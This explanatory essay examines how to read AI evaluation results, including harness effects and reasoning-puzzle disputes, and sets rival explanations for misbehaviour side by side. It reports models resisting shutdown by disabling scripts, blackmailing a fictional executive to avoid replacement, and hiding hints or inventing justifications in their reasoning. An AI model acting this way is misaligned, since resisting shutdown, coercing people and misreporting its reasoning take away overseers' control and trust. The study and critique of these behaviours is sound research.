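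Sayash Kapoor, one of CORE-Bench's creators, reported that changing the harness raised Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 78%, and that correcting the grading then raised it to 95%. The harness added 36 points and the grading correction added 17, but this split could differ if the changes were made in the opposite order. If the better harness produced more answers of the kind that the old scorer wrongly rejected, correcting the grading first would have added fewer points.

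### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. They tested the models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

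On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, but on medium ones the reasoning models were ahead. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote less, although they had tokens left. Supplying the solution algorithm in the prompt hardly helped. From these results, the paper inferred that the models had limits in exact computation and reasoned inconsistently across puzzles, which is a fairly careful reading. The title made a stronger claim, and many people took the study as proof that such models don't reason at all.

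The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, came within days. Alex Lawsen wrote it with Claude Opus, and later said it had started as a joke and contained mistakes. But it raised several objections worth checking.

One objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle is impossible, and Apple's scorer counted every attempt as a failure. The objection is correct, but it doesn't explain every failure, because the models Apple tested were already failing with three pairs, where a solution takes 11 moves.

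Another explanation was that the models ran out of tokens. At roughly 10 tokens per move, ten disks need about 10,000 tokens and thirteen need about 82,000, more than the 64,000 available. The limit can explain failures at thirteen disks and above, but accuracy had already reached zero by about ten. In some transcripts, the model stopped on purpose and wrote that the list would be too long. Those responses didn't do what the prompt asked, but the model may still have been able to work out the moves.

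Lawsen also asked models for a short program that prints the moves, and they managed it for fifteen disks. This is good evidence that they knew the algorithm, but it doesn't show that they could carry it out step by step for thousands of moves, which is what Apple had tested.

The sudden collapse also has a simpler possible explanation. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.5% of the time, at every puzzle size, and never corrects a mistake. It will solve five disks (31 moves) in 86% of attempts, seven disks (127 moves) in 53%, and ten disks (1,023 moves) in 0.6%. The score drops sharply even though the error rate per move stays the same. A tester could check this explanation by comparing the error rate per move on small and large puzzles. But rare random errors don't explain why models failed an 11-move puzzle, or why they wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

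In July 2025, a Spanish team repeated two of the puzzles for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. The model struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when the researchers broke the puzzle into smaller steps. It solved River Crossing puzzles with more than a hundred pairs once the researchers used only solvable versions. The Hanoi weakness was therefore at least partly real, but the test itself caused the most dramatic River Crossing failures.

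In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model with no reasoning mode, asked it for one move at a time and took a vote among repeated answers. The success belongs to the whole system, since the harness split up the task and caught slips. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models on November 20, 2026. A proof doesn't show how a model would do on ten disks by hand, but the claim that "these models can't really reason" was a prediction about much more than disks, and it now looks wrong.

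### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reported that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

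The earlier GPT-6 Astra had shown a similar gap in September, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted harness preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long history so that the model can keep using it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one. Constantin (2026) reported this under the headline *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

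A comparison with an older model casts doubt on the headline's causal claim. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test and 38.3% when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and used compaction.

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
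| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The comparison is rough, because OpenAI ran the 38.3% test itself, reportedly on the public games. Still, switching from Sol to GPT-6 Astra on the standard harness adds about 55 points, while switching GPT-6 Astra from the standard to the adapted harness adds about 37. The adapted harness takes one model to 38% and another to nearly 100%, so it can't be the whole explanation of the second score. The headline was wrong to say "not the model", but it could have correctly said that the harness accounted for the *gap* between Astra's two scores.

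The size of that gap also depends on reasoning effort, so no single number measures what the harness contributes. The 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings. With both harnesses at the same setting, the gap is 60 points at medium, 45 at high and 36 at maximum. It narrows because Astra's score on the standard harness rises from 38.6% at medium to 62.7% at maximum, while its score on the adapted harness stays close to 100% throughout.

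We also can't tell from ARC Prize's two scores which part of the adapted harness helps, because the harness changes both the retained reasoning and the handling of long histories. A likely explanation is that Astra does worse when it has to rebuild its plan from notes after every move. Separating the two effects would take two more runs, each with only one of these features.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general-purpose settings open to every customer, if the tester reports the settings and the cost. That seems right to me, though it leaves two legitimate scores. The 100% is relevant to a company deciding whether to use Astra with OpenAI's own tools. Someone comparing models from different developers under the same conditions would need the 70.3%. So would someone who wants to know whether 6.2 improved on its predecessor,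 because the adapted harness left no room to improve.

### Is AI mainly good at counterexamples?

Explanations of success can go wrong in the same way. In August 2026, a popular explanation of AI's results in mathematics was that models are especially good at finding counterexamples, which are cases that disprove a general statement. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorted the advances into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. The mathematician Timothy Gowers observed that counterexamples had settled nearly all of the most famous problems AI had solved, including the unit distance conjecture in geometry and the Jacobian conjecture in algebra.

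Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, didn't endorse the theory. He said it needed a definition of a counterexample and a reason why models would be suited to finding them. A counterexample is hard to define. For example, Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. This refutes the statement that for every number there is a larger odd number that isn't such a sum. So by a naive definition Vinogradov found a counterexample, although mathematicians would call his result a theorem.

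Testing the theory also required a base rate. If many open problems that people solve also turn out to have counterexamples, a long list of AI counterexamples is weak evidence about AI. The August list also consisted of announced successes. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes and not failures, which leaves the success rate unknown. The paper's benchmark fixes 68 open problems in advance and gives every model $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. These results give a success rate, but two solutions are far too few to compare proofs with counterexamples.

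Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that 78 of the 372 results OpenAI released in October (21%) were counterexamples. In December, djbinder compared AI with people on the 300 most-discussed open problems. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results and about a quarter of human results over the past decade.

This rules out the claim that AI results are mainly counterexamples, and there is no sign that AI leans towards them more than people do. It is still unclear whether a model is more likely to succeed when a conjecture is false than when it is true. Testing this would require knowing how many of the conjectures posed to the model were false, which nobody knows because the problems were open. Leech and colleagues put the number of problems posed at about 4,000. If 10% of those were false conjectures, the model refuted 78 of 400, or about 20%, and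 got results on 294 of the other 3,600, or about 8%, so it would have been much more successful on false conjectures. If 30% were false, the rates would be 6.5% and 10.5%, and it would have been less successful on them.

### A restrained explanation

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a good example of how to explain a surprising result. In a randomised trial in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

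METR randomised access to AI, which supports the claim that allowing AI slowed these developers down on these tasks. The experiment doesn't explain why, because METR randomised nothing else. So the researchers listed 20 possible factors and sorted them by the evidence for each.

They judged that five factors had probably contributed to the slowdown: the developers' overoptimism about AI, their familiarity with the projects, the size and complexity of the code, the unreliability of the AI's output, and the unwritten knowledge about each project that the AI lacked. The evidence for familiarity came from comparing tasks within the trial, where the slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew more about. The evidence for unreliability was that developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They classed other factors, such as inexperience with the tools, as "unclear". They listed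 a few more as unlikely to matter, including outdated models, since the developers mostly had models among the best at the time.

METR also warned that the result might not apply to other developers, other projects or later tools. Many people left out that warning and cited the 19% as a fact about AI and programming in general.

In February 2026 METR reported on a second trial, begun in August 2025. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with a margin of error from 15% less to 9% more. The trial was probably missing the tasks where AI helped most, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and some people wouldn't join at all if it meant working without it. METR concluded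 that AI was likely speeding developers up more than it had in early 2025, but that the new figures were a poor measure of how much and that it needed a different design.

The follow-up made the old explanations less useful without refuting the first result, which was about early 2025. Unreliable output, for example, may explain the slowdown in the first trial but have little to do with newer tools.

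### What evaluation cards ask for

An evaluation card is a standard form that accompanies a score, much as a label accompanies a medicine. Jo and Wilson propose one with four parts:

- what a higher score is supposed to mean
- whether the tasks draw on distinct skills, and which
- which sources of variation the tester held fixed or averaged over
- whether the conclusion survives under another plausible theory of capability, and if not, possible reasons for the difference

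They concede that a developer who only wants a quick number to guide the next round of work may find this excessive. But they answer that people tend to pass the number on and end up using it for claims about progress or safety.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) takes a more automated approach, because authors have rarely kept up with forms they must fill in by hand. Its system collects published results and flags missing details, such as the prompt template, temperature, token limit or reasoning setting. It records whether the developer or an outsider ran the test, and whether other reports of the same score agree. It also traces each number to the exact test behind it. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 "on MATH" refers to accuracy on one part of a 500-question version.

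The analysis covered about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score was missing. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold about half the time.

On Jo and Wilson's form, the entry for GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% would have to name the adapted harness under the third heading, and the 70.3% would go under the fourth.

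## When a model misbehaves in a test, how can rival explanations be told apart?

When a model misbehaves in a test, people often explain the behaviour by what the model wanted. In July 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some OpenAI models had disabled a script that was about to shut them down. A model might do that because it values its own survival, but it might also be trying to finish its task, misunderstanding its instructions or treating the situation as a puzzle. Researchers have since tested several of these explanations.

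### Palisade's shutdown test

Palisade gave each model some simple maths problems. Partway through, the model received a notice that asking for the next problem would cause its computer to shut down. The model could accept this or tamper with the shutdown script and carry on. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of the first 100 runs.

Palisade then added an instruction to "allow yourself to be shut down". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, but three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged the script. Commenters objected that the prompt now contained two conflicting instructions, because a model can't finish its problems on a computer that is off. Palisade responded with clearer prompts, including one that told the model to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". The strongest said that the shutdown instruction took priority over "literally any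 other instruction". Resistance fell but did not disappear. Codex-mini, an OpenAI coding model, still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it with the task unfinished.

Palisade also tested for a survival motive. Changing "yourself" to "the machine" reduced resistance in o3 but not in the other models. Adding a warning that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would "never run again", raised resistance in every model tested. Palisade was cautious about this result because it thought the models had probably recognised such an odd warning as fiction. One of its researchers wrote that a survival drive was only one hypothesis, and mostly not a good explanation of what they had seen.

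### Google DeepMind's reply

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the model's reasoning just after the shutdown notice. In runs where Gemini was told to comply and did not, it wrote that it needed to finish its main task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also wrote that the notice might be part of the real challenge.

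This suggested that the instructions were the problem, so the team changed them. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs.

| Version of the test | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Instructions don't mention shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions say to comply with a shutdown notice | 84% |
| Instructions say that shutdown has priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
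| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs on each of the last three versions. The team concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive did. It did not rule out a mild preference for staying on, but thought this test was too noisy to measure one.

The 7% is less alarming than it looks because the team counted any action other than requesting the next problem as non-compliance. A model that looked at a file or tried to submit its answers early was counted the same way as one that tampered with the script. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two teams' rates can't be compared directly.

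The clearer prompt also changed two things at once by giving shutdown priority and instructing the model to keep requesting problems. The team added the second instruction because Gemini sometimes stopped issuing commands, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement from 84% to 100% may therefore have come from clarifying the procedure.

The test in the last row is better evidence because the resistance disappears when the instructions stay the same and only the conflict between the task and the shutdown is removed.

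Unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation, though. In Palisade's first tests, Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus faced the same conflict as o3 but never resisted shutdown, even without an instruction to allow it. The ambiguity explains why the models had to choose between finishing the task and allowing shutdown, but something about o3 must explain why it usually chose the task.

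One possible explanation is training. Developers train reasoning models on many automatically graded tasks, so a model may act as if its answer will always be graded. A commenter on Palisade's results tested this idea with a prompt saying the model would earn points for the task unless a shutdown notice arrived, and after that only for shutting down. With the best version of this prompt, adding the "never run again" warning did not noticeably increase resistance to shutdown. The commenter had tuned the prompt on two of the models, so the results for those two deserve less weight than the results for the others.

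### What survived explicit instructions

Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models tampered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials, even though the prompt explicitly told them not to.

That maximum doesn't show how much the models differed. The philosopher David Thorstad gives some of the figures in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, initially resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user's prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the prompt added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, and to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown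 priority over "literally any other instruction".

Grok 4's results fit poorly with the ambiguity explanation. The sentence about interfering with the task resolves the conflict that supposedly caused the resistance, yet it reduced resistance by only 5 percentage points. Much stronger wording removed nearly all of the remaining resistance. Perhaps Grok 4 understood the milder instruction but gave it too little weight. The DeepMind team did not test Grok 4, so its results can't be used to check this.

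Thorstad gives several reasons not to conclude much from the study. It used one task, in which no model could do serious harm, and most of the resistance that persisted under clear instructions came from one model out of thirteen. These are good reasons to doubt that shutdown resistance is widespread or catastrophic, but they matter less for explaining why Grok 4 resisted.

The effect of the system prompt is harder to explain. A system prompt holds the developer's instructions, and OpenAI trains its models to put these above the user's. Moving the shutdown instruction there should have made its priority clearer, so if ambiguity were the problem, the models should have obeyed more often. Instead, Schlatter and colleagues found that they were consistently *less* likely to obey. A survival drive would not explain why the location matters either. Maybe the models give more weight to instructions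 close to the task. One could test that by keeping both instructions in the user's prompt and varying their order and the distance between them.

### If the behaviour stops, was there no motive?

A model that allows itself to be shut down as soon as it is clearly told to may still have had a preference against shutdown, just as an employee who stays late when the boss insists may still have wanted to go home.

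Suppose Gemini 2.5 Pro has no preference about shutdown, a weak preference against it that gives way to a clear instruction, or a strong one that would make it resist in at least 1% of runs whatever the prompt said. If the preference is strong, the chance of 1,000 compliant runs in a row is at most about 1 in 23,000. If it is weak or absent, we would expect all 1,000 runs to be compliant. Someone who initially gave each possibility a probability of one third should, after seeing 1,000 compliant runs, give about one half to no preference, one half to a weak one and almost nothing to a strong one. The probability that Gemini has *some* preference against shutdown has then fallen from two thirds to one half, so the runs are evidence against such a preference but don't rule it out.

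Threatening a model with replacement doesn't help much to distinguish a weak preference for survival from none. The DeepMind team added the threat to a prompt that already produced full compliance, so a weak preference was unlikely to show. Palisade's "never run again" warning did raise resistance, but its dramatic wording may have led the models to act out a familiar story. A useful control would be an equally dramatic warning about something else, such as that the computer holds the only copy of a museum's archive. If resistance rose just as much, concern for the model's own survival probably wouldn't explain the increase.

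Another approach is to give the model a choice that no instruction settles. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) introduced a test in which a model judges whether to replace one piece of software with another. As *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes it, the model plays the deployed system in one version and the candidate to replace it in the other. The model shows bias if it invents switching costs when it would be replaced and dismisses the same costs when it would be the replacement. Because the costs are the same in both versions, this is a better test of self-preservation than a maths task with a shutdown notice. The model could still be role-playing, since the prompt tells it which part to play.

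Even a clear result in such a test can be described cautiously. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) has a small model choose between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. The paper calls a KEEP answer "self-preservation-like" but says that such an answer does not demonstrate a self-preservation objective, motive or intention.

The online discussion of the DeepMind results ended in a disagreement about what "self-preservation" should mean. One of the investigators distinguished a narrow kind, where a model resists shutdown only because shutdown would stop the task somebody has just given it, from a general kind, where training has made the model inclined to preserve itself whatever the task. The investigator thought the narrow kind could explain all the data.

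A critic replied that the narrow kind was the worry all along. According to instrumental convergence, staying switched on is useful for almost any goal, so an agent that works this out afresh in each task will act much like one with a lasting survival drive. The critic also doubted that developers could keep up by adding instructions, since an instruction about shutdown doesn't prevent other unwanted shortcuts.

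They disagreed mainly about whether people can control a model's goals. The investigator thought the worst outcomes were fairly avoidable if developers could write a limit in plain words and the model reliably ranked it above the task. The critic expected training on longer tasks to make such reasoning influence models more. The 2025 results don't favour either of them, because both expected those models to obey an explicit enough instruction. Thorstad raises a problem for the critic's argument. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, so survival could help with one of them without helping on balance.

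### Lessons from ape language

Researchers have the same dispute about "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't share. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, compare this research with the attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s.

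In the best-known ape anecdote, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. She may have been inventing a name, or she may just have signed "water" and then "bird" because she saw both. Nobody had worked out how often apes would produce such pairs by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs, and that Nim's sixteen-sign "sentence" was mostly repeated requests for an orange.

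Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in work on scheming, where some famous evidence is anecdotal. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and falsely told the worker it was blind. Retellings often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

Other studies lack a suitable control. In one, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did so. This result fits deliberate underperformance, but it also fits models just following instructions. In another, researchers counted unexpected moves as hacking a chess game, though these might just have been bad moves.

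Summerfield and colleagues' most useful example for the shutdown case is a prompt with an instruction to recommend dessert A and a statement that dessert B is better. Nobody would worry if a model wavered between the two. They argue that a model wavering between "solve the problems" and "shut down" is in formally the same position, and that only the cover story is frightening. Researchers could test this by matching the two prompts for length, order and strength of wording, then checking whether models disobey more often when the neglected instruction is about shutdown.

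Finally, they object to words such as "pretending" and "willing", which attribute beliefs and desires to a model. They compare a model to an actor, since we learn little about how an actor behaves offstage from a convincing performance as a gangster.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had worked on several of the criticised papers, accepted much of this. He agreed that controls are essential for measuring propensity, meaning how likely a model is to misbehave in practice. He thought they mattered less for red-teaming, where testers deliberately search for failures, because a single failure refutes the claim that a model always follows its developer's rules. That is correct, as long as nobody later cites the failure as a measure of how often the model misbehaves.

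He rejected the complaint about mental language. He argued that if a model plays characters, it makes sense to talk about what a character believes and wants, and that companies deploy the assistant character. This seems a good answer to the actor comparison, because the public mostly deals with the role rather than whatever lies behind it. But it doesn't settle whether the character in an invented emergency behaves like the one that answers ordinary requests.

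Hubinger's point about red-teaming is related to a broader argument that a harmful act matters whatever its motive. If an agent disables a shutdown script in a power station, the operators have lost control of the agent, whether it wanted to live or misread its instructions. The DeepMind team agreed that the original finding raised a legitimate concern, but called it accident risk. In a July 2026 follow-up to its own tests, Anthropic argued that documented acts, such as an agent altering records, give developers something concrete to measure and guard against.

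The reason the model misbehaved still affects what to do next. Clearer prompts should work if the model was confused, but if it was acting on a general drive, they may only hide the problem until the model meets a situation the prompts don't cover.

### The blackmail tests

Anthropic's 2025 blackmail tests led to a longer list of explanations. In the tests, an AI agent at a fictional company reads emails showing that an executive, Kyle, is having an affair and plans to shut the agent down at 5 p.m. Anthropic tested 16 models, and many threatened to expose the affair. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) gives blackmail rates as high as 96%.

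A conflict between goals can't be the full explanation here, because most models still blackmailed Kyle when Anthropic gave the agent no explicit goal and told it that its replacement had the same priorities. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the setup.

The scenario itself may have pushed the models toward blackmail, because it left few other ways to prevent the shutdown. One study cited in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* gave ten models an outside channel for raising concerns, and the blackmail rate fell from 38.73% to 1.21%. So the lack of another option contributed a great deal. This doesn't rule out self-preservation, since a model acting to preserve itself may also use such a channel instead of blackmail.

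Perhaps the models knew it was a test and played along. Against this, they blackmailed *more* often when their reasoning treated the situation as real. But this is only a correlation, with the same weakness as the link between suspicion and cheating in *CheatBench*. A later replication with five newer models intervened by telling them that they were being evaluated. They behaved slightly better, though the rate of harm stayed high. (Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never misbehaved in any version.)

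The models often wrote about their own survival, and *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether those sentences affected the outcome. The researchers took 20 transcripts ending in blackmail from each of four open models, cut each transcript at every sentence, and had the model rewrite the rest 100 times from each cut. Because models often return to an idea after it is removed, the researchers kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared.

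Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were the easiest to remove, and removing them changed almost nothing. The researchers measured a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003, where zero means that two sets of probabilities are identical. With only two possible outcomes, 0.002 would correspond to a shift in the probability of one outcome from 50% to about 53%. Sentences that formed a plan had more effect.

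This is good evidence that the *stated* survival reasons did little to produce the blackmail in these four models. It is weaker evidence about the threat of shutdown, which stayed in the prompt throughout and could influence a model without appearing in its reasoning. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also co-wrote this study, so it isn't fully independent of the DeepMind reply.

Anthropic later looked for the cause of the behaviour in Claude 4's training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) began with three hypotheses in *Teaching Claude Why*. The model's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing. The behaviour might have spread from something bad in the rest of its training. Or its safety training might have had gaps, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from internet text. They now think the gaps were largely responsible,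 since nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model used no tools.

Several experiments support this. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training were tied to the Claude character. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Training on examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

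These results show that good stories can reduce blackmail, but not that bad stories caused it. Aspirin can relieve a headache even though a lack of aspirin didn't cause it. A direct test would be to train two models from scratch, one with the stories about evil AI and one without, and compare them.

Kutasov and colleagues wrote only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. In a public post quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic named "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" as the original source, though it kept the qualifier "we believe". The Next Web (2026) then wrote that "Claude did what the stories said it would do". The evidence stayed the same, but the explanation became simpler and more certain, and the gap in the safety training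 nearly disappeared from it.

Not all of these explanations compete. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found that internal representations of emotions causally influence how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmails. This finding concerns what happens inside the model during a run, so it could be true even if training also left a gap and the scenario offered no better option. Self-preservation and role-play are closer to real rivals, because each could produce the blackmail without the other. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for self-preservation as a "weak positive" and finds that the evidence can't yet separate that motive from simpler reactions to the scenario.

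### Writing down the rivals first

Most of these rival explanations came after the results, often from other teams. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, want researchers to write down two to five explanations in advance, test each one, and report which remain plausible. Listing them first makes it harder to treat any result as support for the explanation they favour. A researcher who had noted that self-preservation and role-play both predict more resistance after a "never run again" warning would have known before the first run that the warning couldn't distinguish the two.

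They also ask researchers to say which of three levels of evidence they have:

- *Behavioural* evidence shows that a model does something at a certain rate in a certain setup.
- *Functional* evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has harmful effects in a realistic setting.
- *Causal-mechanistic* evidence shows why the behaviour happens. It requires an intervention, together with tests of other explanations.

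A study doesn't have to follow these in order. The cause in a causal claim can be a prompt or a training signal as well as something inside the network. Behavioural evidence also needs a fixed scoring rule. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same model outputs with different AI judges and cut-offs, the rate of "misaligned" answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

One objection is that waiting for strong evidence could be dangerous. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies, for example, used calls for more research to delay regulation. Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring, incident reporting and further tests. Their demand is about how researchers describe the evidence, and a company can take precautions against a possible survival drive without announcing it has found one.

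Their list of possible causes for such behaviour fits the shutdown case well.

| Explanation | A test that bears on it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | Say that shutdown has priority | No resistance in Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 or o4-mini; Grok 4 needed the strongest wording |
| A trained habit of finishing tasks | Move the shutdown to after the task | No resistance in Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 or o4-mini |
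| Role-play or puzzle-solving | Say that the notice is real and not part of the exercise | Indirect evidence only, from Gemini's reasoning |
| Self-preservation | Threaten the model with permanent deletion or replacement | More resistance with Palisade's prompt, none with DeepMind's clearer one |

The behavioural claim is well supported. Several models disabled a shutdown mechanism, some often, and the rates depend heavily on the model and the prompt. There is hardly any functional evidence, because only a set of easy maths problems was at stake.

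At the causal level, the interventions support the explanation in the title of Palisade's paper, that incomplete tasks induce the resistance. The DeepMind team's control also supports it, so the two groups disagree less than their argument suggests. For the models tested, a fair summary is that some will disable a shutdown script to finish a task unless the prompt makes it very clear that they shouldn't. None of these experiments established the causal-mechanistic claim that AI models resist shutdown because they want to survive.

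## What is a model's own explanation worth as evidence?

Someone who wants to know why a model misbehaved can read the chain of thought it wrote beforehand or ask it for an explanation afterwards. The chain of thought may have helped to cause the act. The later explanation can't have caused it and may not even depend on what the model did. News stories often quote both kinds of text as confessions despite this difference.

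### What each text can depend on

A model's chain of thought becomes input for what it generates next. If an agent writes "the tests will fail, so I'll edit the tests", that sentence is part of the input for its next command. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from a prompt to an answer. The prompt can shape the reasoning, which then shapes the answer, or it can affect the answer directly while the reasoning merely looks plausible. Both routes can produce the same text, so researchers can't tell them apart just by reading it. They have to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, as Macar and colleagues did when they removed sentences about survival from blackmail transcripts and found almost no effect.

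A model's later explanation of a run depends on the question and on what is still in its context. In the same session, that may include the agent's commands and their results, but if the session was long, the software may have condensed the history, discarded the reasoning or switched to another model. In a new chat, the model has no record of the run unless someone supplies one.

When a model is asked to explain an action, it may also no longer have access to information that influenced the action. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that save memories, skills and workflow rules, which then influence later tasks. If a saved note led an agent to delete a file, and the agent can't see that note when someone asks about the deletion, it can name the real cause only by luck.

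A model asked to explain its behaviour will probably give an answer even if it doesn't know the cause. In an example from the blog AI Weirdness, ChatGPT was told that it had once urged a startup to hire a giraffe as its chief executive. It had given no such advice, but it went along with the story and apologised. This is confabulation, a fluent and sincere-sounding account that doesn't reflect the real cause, and the example shows that a model can produce one even when there was no real event to explain. An explanation is evidence for a cause only if the model would have been less likely to write it had the cause been something else.

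### Planted hints

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the standard test of chains of thought in 2023. They added misleading features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an answer credited to an expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their reasoning. The design is strong because the researchers added the features themselves, so they know one real cause of the new answers.

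Anthropic used the same design in 2025 on two models trained to reason before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. For a group of hints that included a message that the model had "gained unauthorized access" to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

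Anthropic then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned using the hint less than 2% of the time. They often made up a justification for the wrong answer. A reader of such a transcript would conclude that the model had misunderstood the subject, when it had learned to follow the hint.

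Later studies found higher rates. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models with downloadable weights and examined 10,276 cases where a hint had changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules (79.4% for stolen answers) and least often acknowledged a claim that they had given the same answer before (35.5%).

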